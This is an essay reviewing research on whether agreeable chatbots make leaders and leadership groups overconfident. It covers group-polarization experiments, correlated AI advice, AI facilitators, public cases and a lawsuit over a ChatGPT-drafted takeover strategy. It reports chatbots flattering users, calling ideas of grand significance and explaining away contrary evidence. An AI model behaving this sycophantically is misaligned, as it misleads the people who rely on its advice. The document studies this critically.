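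Some evidence points the other way. See and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people sometimes pay more attention to information that serves their goals, so a leader who badly wants the right answer might welcome criticism. ITPro reports that 70% of leaders in Confluent's survey said they second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with AI recommendations. The powerful students behaved quite differently. But the survey is weak, and people may overstate how open-minded they are.

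On balance, power seems more likely to protect leaders from criticism than from flattery. Park and colleagues' survey of chief executives fits this, since the flattered ones heard as much bad news as others and still changed course less. Nobody has tested the idea directly, but a test would be cheap. Researchers could repeat the photograph experiment with an adviser who always agrees, and ask participants how sure they are before and after the advice.

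### Expertise, staff and practice

Leaders have some protections that online volunteers lack, most obviously knowledge of their own business. The executives in the American and British panels regularly forecast their firms' sales and employment for the coming year, and Yotzov and colleagues found that the forecasts closely matched the results. Executives who predict their own sales this well probably won't abandon a forecast because of a chatbot's enthusiastic response. Knowledge also reduced the effect of one-sided facts and flattery in the experiment on ranked-choice voting.

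But leaders may turn to chatbots most on subjects they don't know. Kyle asked about antimatter and quantum physics. Korn Ferry reports that one Fortune 500 chief executive told Westerman he had to make big decisions about AI but had "no one to ask the stupid questions to". Asking a chatbot basic questions in private is probably better than not asking, but a leader's expertise may be of little use in the conversations where she relies on the chatbot most.

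Staff can catch errors only if they see the advice and are willing to object. Nobody outside Kyle's department could read his prompts until the department answered a formal request. Korn Ferry says that only about three in ten executives feel comfortable questioning their leaders, though it doesn't name the study. In La Fosse's *New survey shows business leaders are the biggest AI risk to organisations*, 93% of top executives said they had made AI-informed decisions based on inaccurate data, and 40% reported serious consequences for the business. La Fosse recruits and trains technology staff, so it benefits if people think bosses lack skills, and its survey covered only the technology workforce. A figure as high as 93% may also include trivial mistakes. Still, executives were reporting their own errors, which people don't usually exaggerate, and any checks their companies had didn't stop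 those errors.

Practice might also help, since people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Most executives in the central banks' panels use it that often. However, 41% of those executives used it for no more than an hour a week, which isn't much time to learn how a chatbot's answers change with the wording of a question. Executives at younger firms, and at firms with younger directors, used AI the most. Some of these firms are probably run by founders who are well practiced with chatbots and whom few people can overrule.

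Researchers could run a simpler version of the sales-forecasting experiment for managers on the same panels to test whether a chatbot sways executives more than their employees. The British panel alone collects about 2,500 responses a month and later records the firms' actual sales. A random half of the executives would consult a chatbot before submitting their usual forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues have already asked American employees, as well as executives, about AI. Employees could make the same forecasts, with and without a chatbot, for comparison.

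## What happens when a whole group consults AI

If a chatbot makes the chief executive slightly surer of the deal, she still has to discuss it with five colleagues. They could undo that effect by disagreeing, or they could agree with her, since they already leaned towards buying, and make her even surer. Some of them have probably asked a chatbot too. The fourth point in dispute is whether these individual effects add up or cancel out in a group. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with strangers, not from real leadership groups.

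### How like-minded groups move

Research on group polarization began with a 1961 study of risk by James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT. He asked management students to advise people facing a gamble, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. The students named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the gamble, first alone and then in groups that had to agree. The groups generally accepted more risk than their members had alone. Later researchers found that groups became more cautious on problems where members already leaned towards caution, so discussion strengthened whichever leaning a group started with.

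In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes. French secondary-school students privately rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them in groups of four until they agreed on ratings, and then rated everything again in private. They started out mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly critical of Americans. The ratings they agreed on were warmer towards de Gaulle and harsher towards Americans. The final private ratings help show whether people changed their minds or only gave way in public. In this line of research, much of the shift usually persists in private.

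According to EBSCO's reference entry on group polarization, Moscovici and Zavalloni concluded that the effect is likely whenever a topic matters personally to the people discussing it, as a leader's own plans usually do. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* (1988) summarises eleven experiments, mostly from West Germany, on willingness to take risks, estimates of probability and negotiating positions, all of which leadership groups discuss.

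In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies by text in groups of three. The researchers wanted every group to include a supporter and an opponent, but opinion on two of the policies was so lopsided that 88 of the 391 groups lacked one or the other. In these one-sided groups, average extremity, scored from 0 (neutral) to 3, rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. The mixed groups went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change that could be due to chance.

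On the 0-to-100 scale of the acquisition example, the shift in the one-sided groups would be about five points. That is about twice the 2.68 points that Rathje and colleagues found after a chat with an agreeable chatbot, although the topics and designs differ too much for an exact comparison. Five minutes with people who agree may therefore move a leader at least as far as five minutes with an agreeable chatbot, which gives some support to the view that the people around a leader matter more than the AI.

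### Why discussion has this effect

Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, gives two explanations that "have stood the test of time". One is that members pool their arguments. If each of six executives knows two reasons to buy that the others haven't thought of, everyone leaves the meeting with ten new ones. The other is that people compare themselves with the group. An executive who thought she was keen on the deal finds that her colleagues are just as keen, so she states her support more strongly to avoid seeming half-hearted.

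Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles in 1986 and concluded that both processes contribute, though pooled arguments tend to have the larger effect. To tell the two processes apart, Vinokur and Burnstein formed discussion groups that combined two camps with opposing views, as described in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978). The camps should have moved further apart if people mainly wanted to match their own side, but closer together if people mainly responded to arguments, because each camp would hear reasons it hadn't considered. In two experiments with 455 students, the camps moved much closer together. The usual group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

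The camps moved least on popular topics, presumably because people already knew the arguments. Few people outside a leadership group have debated its confidential acquisition or the release of its new AI model, so arguments may sway leadership groups more than they sway voters discussing gun control.

An agreeable chatbot could add to the supply of one-sided arguments. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the default model raised a typical supporting point in about 40% of conversations and a typical opposing point in about 26%. Suppose six executives who favour the deal each consult such a model, and suppose that what it tells one of them has no bearing on what it tells the others. The chance that at least one of them hears a given point is then:

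$$1 - 0.60^6 \approx 95\% \text{ (supporting)}, \qquad 1 - 0.74^6 \approx 84\% \text{ (opposing)}$$

Together, the six executives would know nearly the whole case on both sides, so separate consultations could make the group better informed than any of its members, provided they share what they learned. If each executive passes on every supporting point but only half of the opposing ones, the chance that a given objection comes up in the meeting falls from 84% to 57%. Because all six use the same model, they are also likely to get much the same points. If its answers were identical, the group would know no more than one member does.

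It is less clear how a chatbot would affect people's wish to match the group. An executive whose chatbot has praised her reasoning may argue more strongly, and colleagues who compare themselves with her may follow. A chatbot that takes part in the meeting could also count as an extra supporter. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people gave in to a smaller majority when it included a language model.

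Stating a view repeatedly may itself make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their view on an issue and how often they heard other members' views. They found this effect, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. In Li and colleagues' study, people who spent seven minutes writing out their view of a policy before a group discussion became slightly more extreme than people who watched an unrelated video, though the difference disappeared after the discussion. A leader who spends an evening explaining her plan to a chatbot, and reads her own reasons back in better prose, may be doing much the same thing, but no study has tested this with a chatbot.

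### Groupthink under test

The evidence for groupthink is weaker than the evidence for group polarization. Janis based the idea on case studies, most of which he chose because the decision had ended badly. That method can't show how often close-knit groups that behave the same way make good decisions. It also invites hindsight bias, since a historian who knows that an invasion failed will read early agreement as a symptom of groupthink.

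Janis considered group cohesion the main condition for groupthink, but experiments have given that claim only mixed support. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters assess historical accounts of top-level political decisions, including several of Janis's cases. Faults in how a group was organised, such as a leader who promoted a favourite option, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion didn't. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records that Janis had not seen, and argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained it better than a wish for harmony did.

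These criticisms suggest looking at a group's procedure instead of its friendships, though they don't show that leadership groups test their plans well. Procedure here means who speaks first, who controls the options, and whether anybody has the job of objecting. A chatbot affects procedure when it helps the leader arrive with a finished plan.

### One adviser counted three times

A shared chatbot could raise a group's confidence without moving anyone's position, because members may mistake one source for several.

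Suppose, for illustration, that three leaders each think a deal is 60% likely to be good, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each privately asks the same chatbot, which supports the deal. At the meeting, each says they took independent advice and it favoured the deal. Suppose also that an adviser's support should multiply the odds by 1.5, as it would if the adviser were right 60% of the time.

| What the three reports really are | Odds that the deal is good | Justified confidence |
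|---|---|---|
| Three independent opinions | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| One opinion, heard three times | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Agreement the chatbot would have given anyway | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The group believes it is in the top row, so it leaves the meeting 84% confident. That is 15 points too high if the chatbot made one honest assessment, and 24 points too high if it merely agreed with whoever asked. The group can be this overconfident without anyone in the room lying or being careless with the arithmetic.

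*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people counted the same information twice when it reached them through different sources, and their beliefs swung too far as a result. Groups don't reliably correct this error. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments by Fehrler and colleagues in which small groups, like individuals, often treated related signals as independent.

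The three leaders might try to avoid the problem by using chatbots from different companies. That may help less than they expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. For equally accurate advisers, a standard formula converts this into a number of independent opinions:

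$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

Chatbots from three companies would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers, and would justify roughly 71% confidence in the example instead of 69%. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent advisers.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so even models with nothing in common would show some correlation. Spiro also tested models from the GPT-4o generation. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) argue more generally in *More Isn't Always Better* that several advisers help most when their advice is independent, because only independent errors tend to cancel.

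Sasahara and colleagues' mathematics suggests a simple check. Honest, independent advisers who are right 60% of the time will often disagree. All three would give the same answer only 28% of the time, and six would do so only 5% of the time:

$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28, \qquad 0.6^6 + 0.4^6 \approx 0.05$$

When everyone's chatbot supports every plan, leaders should suspect that the chatbots share a source or are simply agreeing with whoever asks. Unanimity can also mean that the question was easy, as Sasahara and colleagues point out. To tell these explanations apart, one leader could ask as a supporter of the deal and another as an opponent. If the chatbot agrees with both, its support is not evidence that the deal is good.

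### An AI that runs the discussion

Some developers have built AI systems to make groups less prone to agreeing too soon. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging test so far. The test used a "hidden profile" task, in which each group member holds part of the information and the right answer becomes clear only when they combine it.

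Groups of three had to pick the best of three candidates for a university post, meaning the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else had, so the group held ten per candidate. The researchers arranged the ratings so that each member's information pointed to a different candidate. Groups often fail at this kind of task because they spend their time discussing what everybody already knows.

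The study included 138 groups. A third talked by text without help. In another third, an AI facilitator based on GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest it messaged members privately. After each new message in the chat, the system judged whether it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative because the group was agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer.

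| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages of agreement, relative to no facilitator | – | +57% | +59% |

Groups made many more correct decisions and also sent about 60% more messages of agreement. More agreement can therefore accompany better decisions, at least when a facilitator has been pushing people to share information and consider alternatives.

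The scoring may overstate the facilitator's benefit, however. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some may have scored better only because a lone holdout joined a majority that already supported the best candidate. The gain in shared information was also modest, and with private messages it could have been due to chance.

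A more serious limit for leadership groups is that the members in Córdova and colleagues' study started out favouring different candidates. The researchers acknowledge that a group whose members all favour the same wrong option would face a harder task. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* by having 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The facts as a whole favoured Eldoron, but the researchers divided them so that each member's share favoured Myloria.

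Groups with a GPT-4o facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of groups with a human one. The differences could be due to chance.

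Missing information doesn't fully explain the failure. In 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator, the facts members mentioned were enough to put Eldoron ahead on a simple count of pros and cons. Most of those groups must have heard the case for the better city and chosen another anyway. Facts about Myloria, the city they had favoured from the start, were more strongly associated with their decisions than facts about Eldoron.

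This is closer to the chief executive's meeting, where everyone arrives in favour of buying. It suggests that raising objections may not be enough. The shared leaning may not be the only reason the two experiments had different results, because Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and smaller groups. Their facilitator argued for alternatives, while the GPT-4o version mainly encouraged people to speak and kept a list of pros and cons.

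### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a default chatbot makes a like-minded group's views more extreme or more confident, either when it advises each member privately or when it takes part in the group's shared discussion.

Simulations with AI agents can't show whether a chatbot strengthens group polarization if the agents don't show the effect that decades of research have found in people. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), researchers had AI agents discuss an issue under conditions modelled on the classic experiments, and group polarization did not appear. In the version where the agents' starting opinions differed most, they settled on a position nearer the centre.

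Li and colleagues came closest to running the missing test. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and the rest watched the unrelated video. The table shows how extremity, on the scale from 0 to 3, changed in the one-sided groups.

| Before the discussion | Change during the discussion | Change over the whole experiment |
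|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the chatbot | +0.24 | +0.34 |
| Writing alone | +0.35 | +0.45 |
| Unrelated video | +0.36 | +0.38 |

The chatbot groups moved least during the discussion, but the difference could be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, they moved almost as much as the groups that watched the video, because people who talked to the chatbot had already become a little more extreme before the discussion. A private conversation with an AI did not reliably protect like-minded groups from polarization.

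The chatbot was also far from ordinary, because Li and colleagues had told it to stay strictly neutral, ask questions and leave people to form their own views. They warn that their results don't represent commercial models. A default model might do worse because it favours the user's side, or better because it supplies facts that the neutral chatbot withheld by design. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that such facts can moderate people's choices. The existing evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger once six people pooled what they had heard.

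In this experiment, all members of a group also prepared in the same way. In a real leadership group, the chief executive might use a chatbot every evening while the finance director never does. The finance director could then be a useful check on the chief executive, or could face a better-prepared opponent.

Córdova and colleagues cite a field experiment in which professionals from one company developed product ideas, alone or in teams, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as teams without it, and adding AI to a team made no significant difference. But the study measured performance, so it doesn't show how AI affected the teams' confidence in their ideas.

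### Speaking up against the boss

The members of the groups in these experiments were equals, but a chief executive can promote or dismiss the people she is talking to. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried to reproduce that imbalance. They formed 24 groups of four Korean adults, with three "seniors" and one "junior" in each. Instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus.

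Each group discussed one business decision without AI and one with an AI based on GPT-4o, which regularly raised objections to the majority's view. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about these messages, so nobody could trace an objection to the junior.

When the AI raised its own objections, juniors were more satisfied with the final decision, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and felt less excluded. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less like the only person who stood out. But juniors who had the secret channel rated their sense of safety in the group at 3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 for juniors without AI, and felt they had less influence.

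Interviews suggest a reason. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors had to watch the group dismiss their argument when the AI presented it, and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Their messages could also arrive late, because the AI waited eight turns before speaking. The size of these effects is uncertain because each version had only 12 juniors and the roles lasted only an hour or two.

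Overall, the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the juniors should have won more often. One risk for leadership groups that adopt an AI objector is that junior members will feel better about the discussion while senior members carry on as before, leaving the team more united behind an unchanged plan.

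### When one-sided preparation helps

De Jong and colleagues claim that a chatbot that helps each member build the best case for her own view need not harm a group. They draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. On this account, people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe and at spotting flaws in what others say. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for one's own view, then works as a division of labour in which each person prepares one side thoroughly and the others check it.

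Suppose six executives are discussing a deal, and each brings three arguments for their own position. If three favour the deal and three oppose it, the group hears nine arguments on each side, and everyone has a reason to look for weak points in the other side's arguments. If all six favour the deal, the group hears eighteen arguments for it and none against, and nobody has much reason to check them.

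The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Vinokur and Burnstein's opposing camps moved towards each other, and Li and colleagues' mixed groups did not become more extreme. Preparing with the neutral chatbot also improved discussion in the mixed groups, where people gave fuller justifications and tried harder to reach agreement, but it made no clear difference in the one-sided groups.

De Jong and colleagues propose a routine for using AI before a meeting, which they have not tested. Members first form their own ideas without it, because people who start with the same chatbot may all frame the problem the same way. A chatbot then helps each member sharpen their argument, with light flattery to make them willing to defend it. Finally, it raises the objections colleagues are likely to make.

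The flattery in the middle step helps only if there are opponents at the meeting. In a cabinet of rivals, ministers may have a better debate after each has polished their own case. In a founder's inner circle, the same step would strengthen only one side, and the chatbot's objections at the end would be the only opposition anyone heard. De Jong and colleagues themselves doubt that AI is a good challenger, since it has no stake in the outcome and people can easily treat its arguments as a formality, as the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study did.

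A human opponent may therefore help more than a better prompt. In Li and colleagues' study, one opponent was enough for a group of three to count as mixed, and the mixed groups showed no reliable rise in extremity. But those opponents had nothing to lose by speaking, so if the chief executive invites someone to argue against the deal, she should choose a person whose career doesn't depend on her.

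## What the public cases show

Few experiments include anyone powerful, and none follows a leader through months of private conversations with a chatbot. People who worry about flattered leaders therefore also cite real cases, and the fifth point in dispute is how strong that evidence is. Most of the cases concern one person's beliefs. Only one well-documented case, a dispute over a video game studio, links a company's action to its chief executive's use of a chatbot.

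### An investor's posts about a hidden system

Geoff Lewis is the founder and managing partner of Bedrock, a technology investment firm that manages more than $2 billion. In November 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was the largest holding in two of its main funds. On 15 July 2025 he posted a video on X about a "non-governmental system" that he said had targeted him. Wilkins reports in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* that Lewis blamed the system for harming more than 7,000 people and ending 12 lives. Nobody can judge a stranger's state of mind from posts like these, and Lewis did not reply to a request for comment.

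Lewis also posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. One of his prompts told ChatGPT to return a "logged containment entry" and to "confirm sealed classification". The reply had a catalogue number, a blacked-out access level and the words "Sealed Classification Confirmed". Readers recognised the style of the SCP Foundation, a website where people write horror stories in the form of secret research files.

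Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Wilkins's *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*, said the SCP site has more than 30 million words, so a model trained on it will continue in that style when a prompt sounds similar. He thought Lewis had happened to use words that triggered the style, and that the replies then led him to write more such prompts. If so, ChatGPT filled in a document whose contents Lewis had already specified, and didn't need to praise him. An executive who asks for a memo confirming that a deal is low-risk could get an equally official-looking result.

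Lewis's account suggests that ChatGPT didn't start his belief. He said his experience of the system went back eight years, to about 2017, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He wrote that he had mapped the system "over years" and that GPT had "independently recognized and sealed the pattern" over months. The chatbot may have made him surer, or more willing to go public, but there is no record of how sure he was before he used it.

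His peers questioned his claims or voiced concern rather than agreeing with him. The investor Austen Allred told him that he shouldn't use ChatGPT for this kind of inference because it finds connections that aren't real. Jordan Burgess, who founded an AI start-up, said ChatGPT would write "semi-coherent gibberish if you ask it to" and urged him to spend more time with people. Others asked his friends and family to check on him. Jason Calacanis, a technology investor and podcast host, said someone should get him help, but also wondered whether the video was performance art.

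All of this came after Lewis went public, and outsiders don't know what his colleagues had said to him before then. Friends can't challenge what they don't know about. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James whose friends knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know how absorbed he was in it until he told them.

Disagreement also has little effect on people whose beliefs lead them to expect it. In the video, Lewis said the system makes the people around its target start to doubt him, and gave examples such as unanswered business emails. Someone who believes this will expect to be doubted whether the doubters are right or wrong, so their doubts give him no reason to change his mind. A chief executive who has decided that her finance director objects to everything has a milder version of the same problem.

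Lewis has kept his job. In September 2025, Bedrock (2025) quoted him as founder and managing partner when it announced a new chief legal and governance officer. His profile on the firm's website, *Geoff Lewis*, gives him the same title, as does an F4 Fund directory entry that mentions events of June 2026. The public record shows no effect on the firm's decisions and no sign that any colleague came to share his belief. Bedrock had invested heavily in OpenAI before the posts.

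Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed that Lewis was unusually susceptible for someone who runs a $2 billion fund, but thought the case contradicted the idea that only people of low status are affected. If the posts were sincere, the case shows that wealth and status don't make a person immune, though a single case can't show whether fund managers are more or less at risk than anyone else.

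### "Vibe physics" on the All-In podcast

Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, made a much milder claim on the All-In podcast of 11 July 2025. He said he had been using ChatGPT and Grok to explore the edge of quantum physics, which he called "vibe physics", and had come "pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs". Landymore reports in *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He's Losing It* that Kalanick also called himself an amateur and said the models' answers needed double-checking.

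Gizmodo reports that his hosts reacted differently. Chamath Palihapitiya built on the idea, saying that once models no longer had to learn from existing knowledge, you could give one a problem and "it would just figure it out". Calacanis asked whether Kalanick was reading too much into a chatbot that was "just trying random stuff at the margins". Kalanick kept his conclusion. He conceded that the models couldn't really come up with new ideas, but blamed this on their reliance on existing knowledge and compared the work to pulling a stubborn donkey.

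The episode is a rare public example of powerful friends discussing a belief that one of them had developed with a chatbot. One friend encouraged the belief and another questioned it, so the episode doesn't show the group coming to share it. Palihapitiya also endorsed a prediction about future models, not Kalanick's physics. The hosts had no decision to make, and nobody measured whether Kalanick's confidence changed during the conversation.

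The hosts had second thoughts on 15 August, after people on social media ridiculed Kalanick. Calacanis suggested a "health check" on him because "smart people can get involved with these AI". Palihapitiya attributed such cases to loneliness, and David Sacks dismissed the concept of AI psychosis. In Gizmodo's account of the two episodes, the hosts discussed whether chatbots could make breakthroughs and later whether Kalanick was well, but nobody asked what his breakthroughs were.

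Press coverage at the time relied on an argument that is now out of date. Gizmodo wrote that chatbots could not make discoveries in quantum physics because they only remix their training data, and Landymore wrote that no language model had discovered anything particularly novel. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

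That doesn't vindicate Kalanick. He was using the much weaker models of mid-2025, and neither article describes a result that a physicist could have checked. A mathematical proof has the advantage that other people, or a computer, can check each step. A sceptical colleague can no longer dismiss a claimed discovery just because it came from a chatbot, but can still ask who has checked it.

### Insiders who were closer to the truth

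A belief that looks extreme to outsiders can also be more accurate than theirs. Leaders of AI companies have long predicted very fast progress, and critics have often called these predictions hype. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months.

Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd calculates that when these leaders promised something within six months, people would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

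Some of the outsiders' errors were much larger. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution less than two years later. Todd was more bullish than most, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

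In 2025, the heads of AI companies held views far from most people's, but their error was smaller than that of the moderates. A researcher who measured only extremity could easily have taken them for an echo chamber, especially since they dealt with one another constantly and had a financial stake in the outcome.

However, these leaders could see unreleased models and partly controlled how fast progress went, advantages that don't carry over to other subjects. They also benefit from optimism about AI, so an optimistic forecast could be right for poor reasons, and their remaining error was in the direction that suited them. Their record on AI progress is weak evidence of how well they judge a merger or whether a model is safe to release. Todd's comparison doesn't cover whether any of them formed their views with a chatbot's help.

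### What the chat logs contain

Public posts and podcasts reveal only a small part of what somebody discussed with a chatbot. Chat logs give a fuller record. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots and for their families.

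The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as claiming that the chatbot was conscious. They then had a language model read every message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. They counted most codes as present at a score of seven or higher. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 77.9% of the time.

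The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that the shift they had described was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP [intellectual property]". Chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against the user's view. Most of their messages showed some sign of sycophancy, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

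These figures show how little a chatbot's enthusiasm can be worth as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot calls every real breakthrough important and says the same of other ideas 37.5% of the time. Hearing this praise should then multiply the user's odds of having made a breakthrough by

$$\frac{1}{0.375} \approx 2.7$$

An idea with one chance in a thousand of being a breakthrough would still have fewer than three chances in a thousand.

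Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that ascribed grand significance than after other messages. This could mean that flattery keeps people talking, or that users already absorbed in an idea both talked longer and drew more praise. Moore and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no logs from comparable users who came to no harm, so they can't tell whether chatbots praise other people just as often. The study also can't show whether leaders get more of this praise or believe it more, because only four participants gave demographic details and the researchers didn't compare people by occupation.

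Two better-known cases bear on whether a warning would protect leaders. Chandra and colleagues discuss Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on anyway. In the simulations, the warned user was much safer than the trusting one, but that user had been told about the flattery before the first message, while Torres and Brooks suspected it only after they had become convinced of their beliefs.

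### Counting the cases

The Human Line Project keeps the most widely quoted count. Chandra and colleagues give almost 300 cases, citing press coverage from late 2025, and the project's founder told Futurism in 2026 that people had submitted 350. The newest figure is 414, from a BBC investigation summarised by Audience Intelligence. According to a March 2026 Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News, the project's stories came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

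The rising count doesn't show that such cases are becoming more common, because more people learn where to send their stories from each news report. The sources also overlap. The project supplied some of the chat logs to Moore and colleagues, and some participants in their study had already appeared in prominent news reports. The project's founder says the study is consistent with the project's 350 cases, but the two are partly based on the same evidence.

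OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users is far larger than any of these counts.

| What is counted | Number | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the Human Line Project | 414 | How many people never contacted it |
| Patients whose psychiatrists' notes suggest that a chatbot may have done harm, in a review cited by Moore and colleagues | 38 | Whether the chatbot caused the harm |
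| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week | About 560,000 | How many would have had them without ChatGPT |

The last number is about 1,350 times the first, but the two measure different things. The number of people whom a chatbot has pushed into a false belief could fall anywhere between them or outside that range.

Estimates from chat logs are also sensitive to small errors, because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detection system wrongly flagged another 0.05%. It would flag 0.07% of users in total, and about seven in ten of those flags would be false alarms. Moore and colleagues had this problem on a small scale when their model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts and two of the researchers confirmed only 82. They recommend caution about any proportion based on a language model's labels,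 because the model can mistake role play for sincere statements and miss euphemisms.

Even an exact count of the cases wouldn't show what caused them. Finding the cause would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and accounting for the prior illness and isolation that clinicians suspect in many cases. A count would also miss most of what matters for leadership groups, because a chief executive who becomes somewhat too sure of an acquisition shows no sign of psychosis and has no reason to contact a support group.

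### A takeover plan from ChatGPT

The closest thing to a documented group decision comes from a lawsuit. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus up to $250 million that depended on later revenue. Krafton promised to leave the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations and to dismiss them only for cause. According to the Delaware judge's ruling in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to the $250 million limit.

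By mid-2025 a sequel was nearly ready, and Krafton projected an extra payment of about $192 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract would make him look like a "pushover". As the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger recount in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Krafton's legal team warned Kim that firing the three for cause would not cancel the payment and would expose the company to legal and reputational risk. He then turned to ChatGPT, which told him that the payment would be "difficult to cancel".

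At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, "Project X", to renegotiate the payment or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote him a strategy in case no deal was reached, which included locking down the studio's publishing platform, preparing a legal defence, and combining pressure with softer incentives to stay. The court found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). On 1 July 2025, Krafton dismissed all three executives.

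In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. It reinstated Gill and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days. The two sides have since settled, and Gill is leaving as part of the deal, according to The Next Web (2026).

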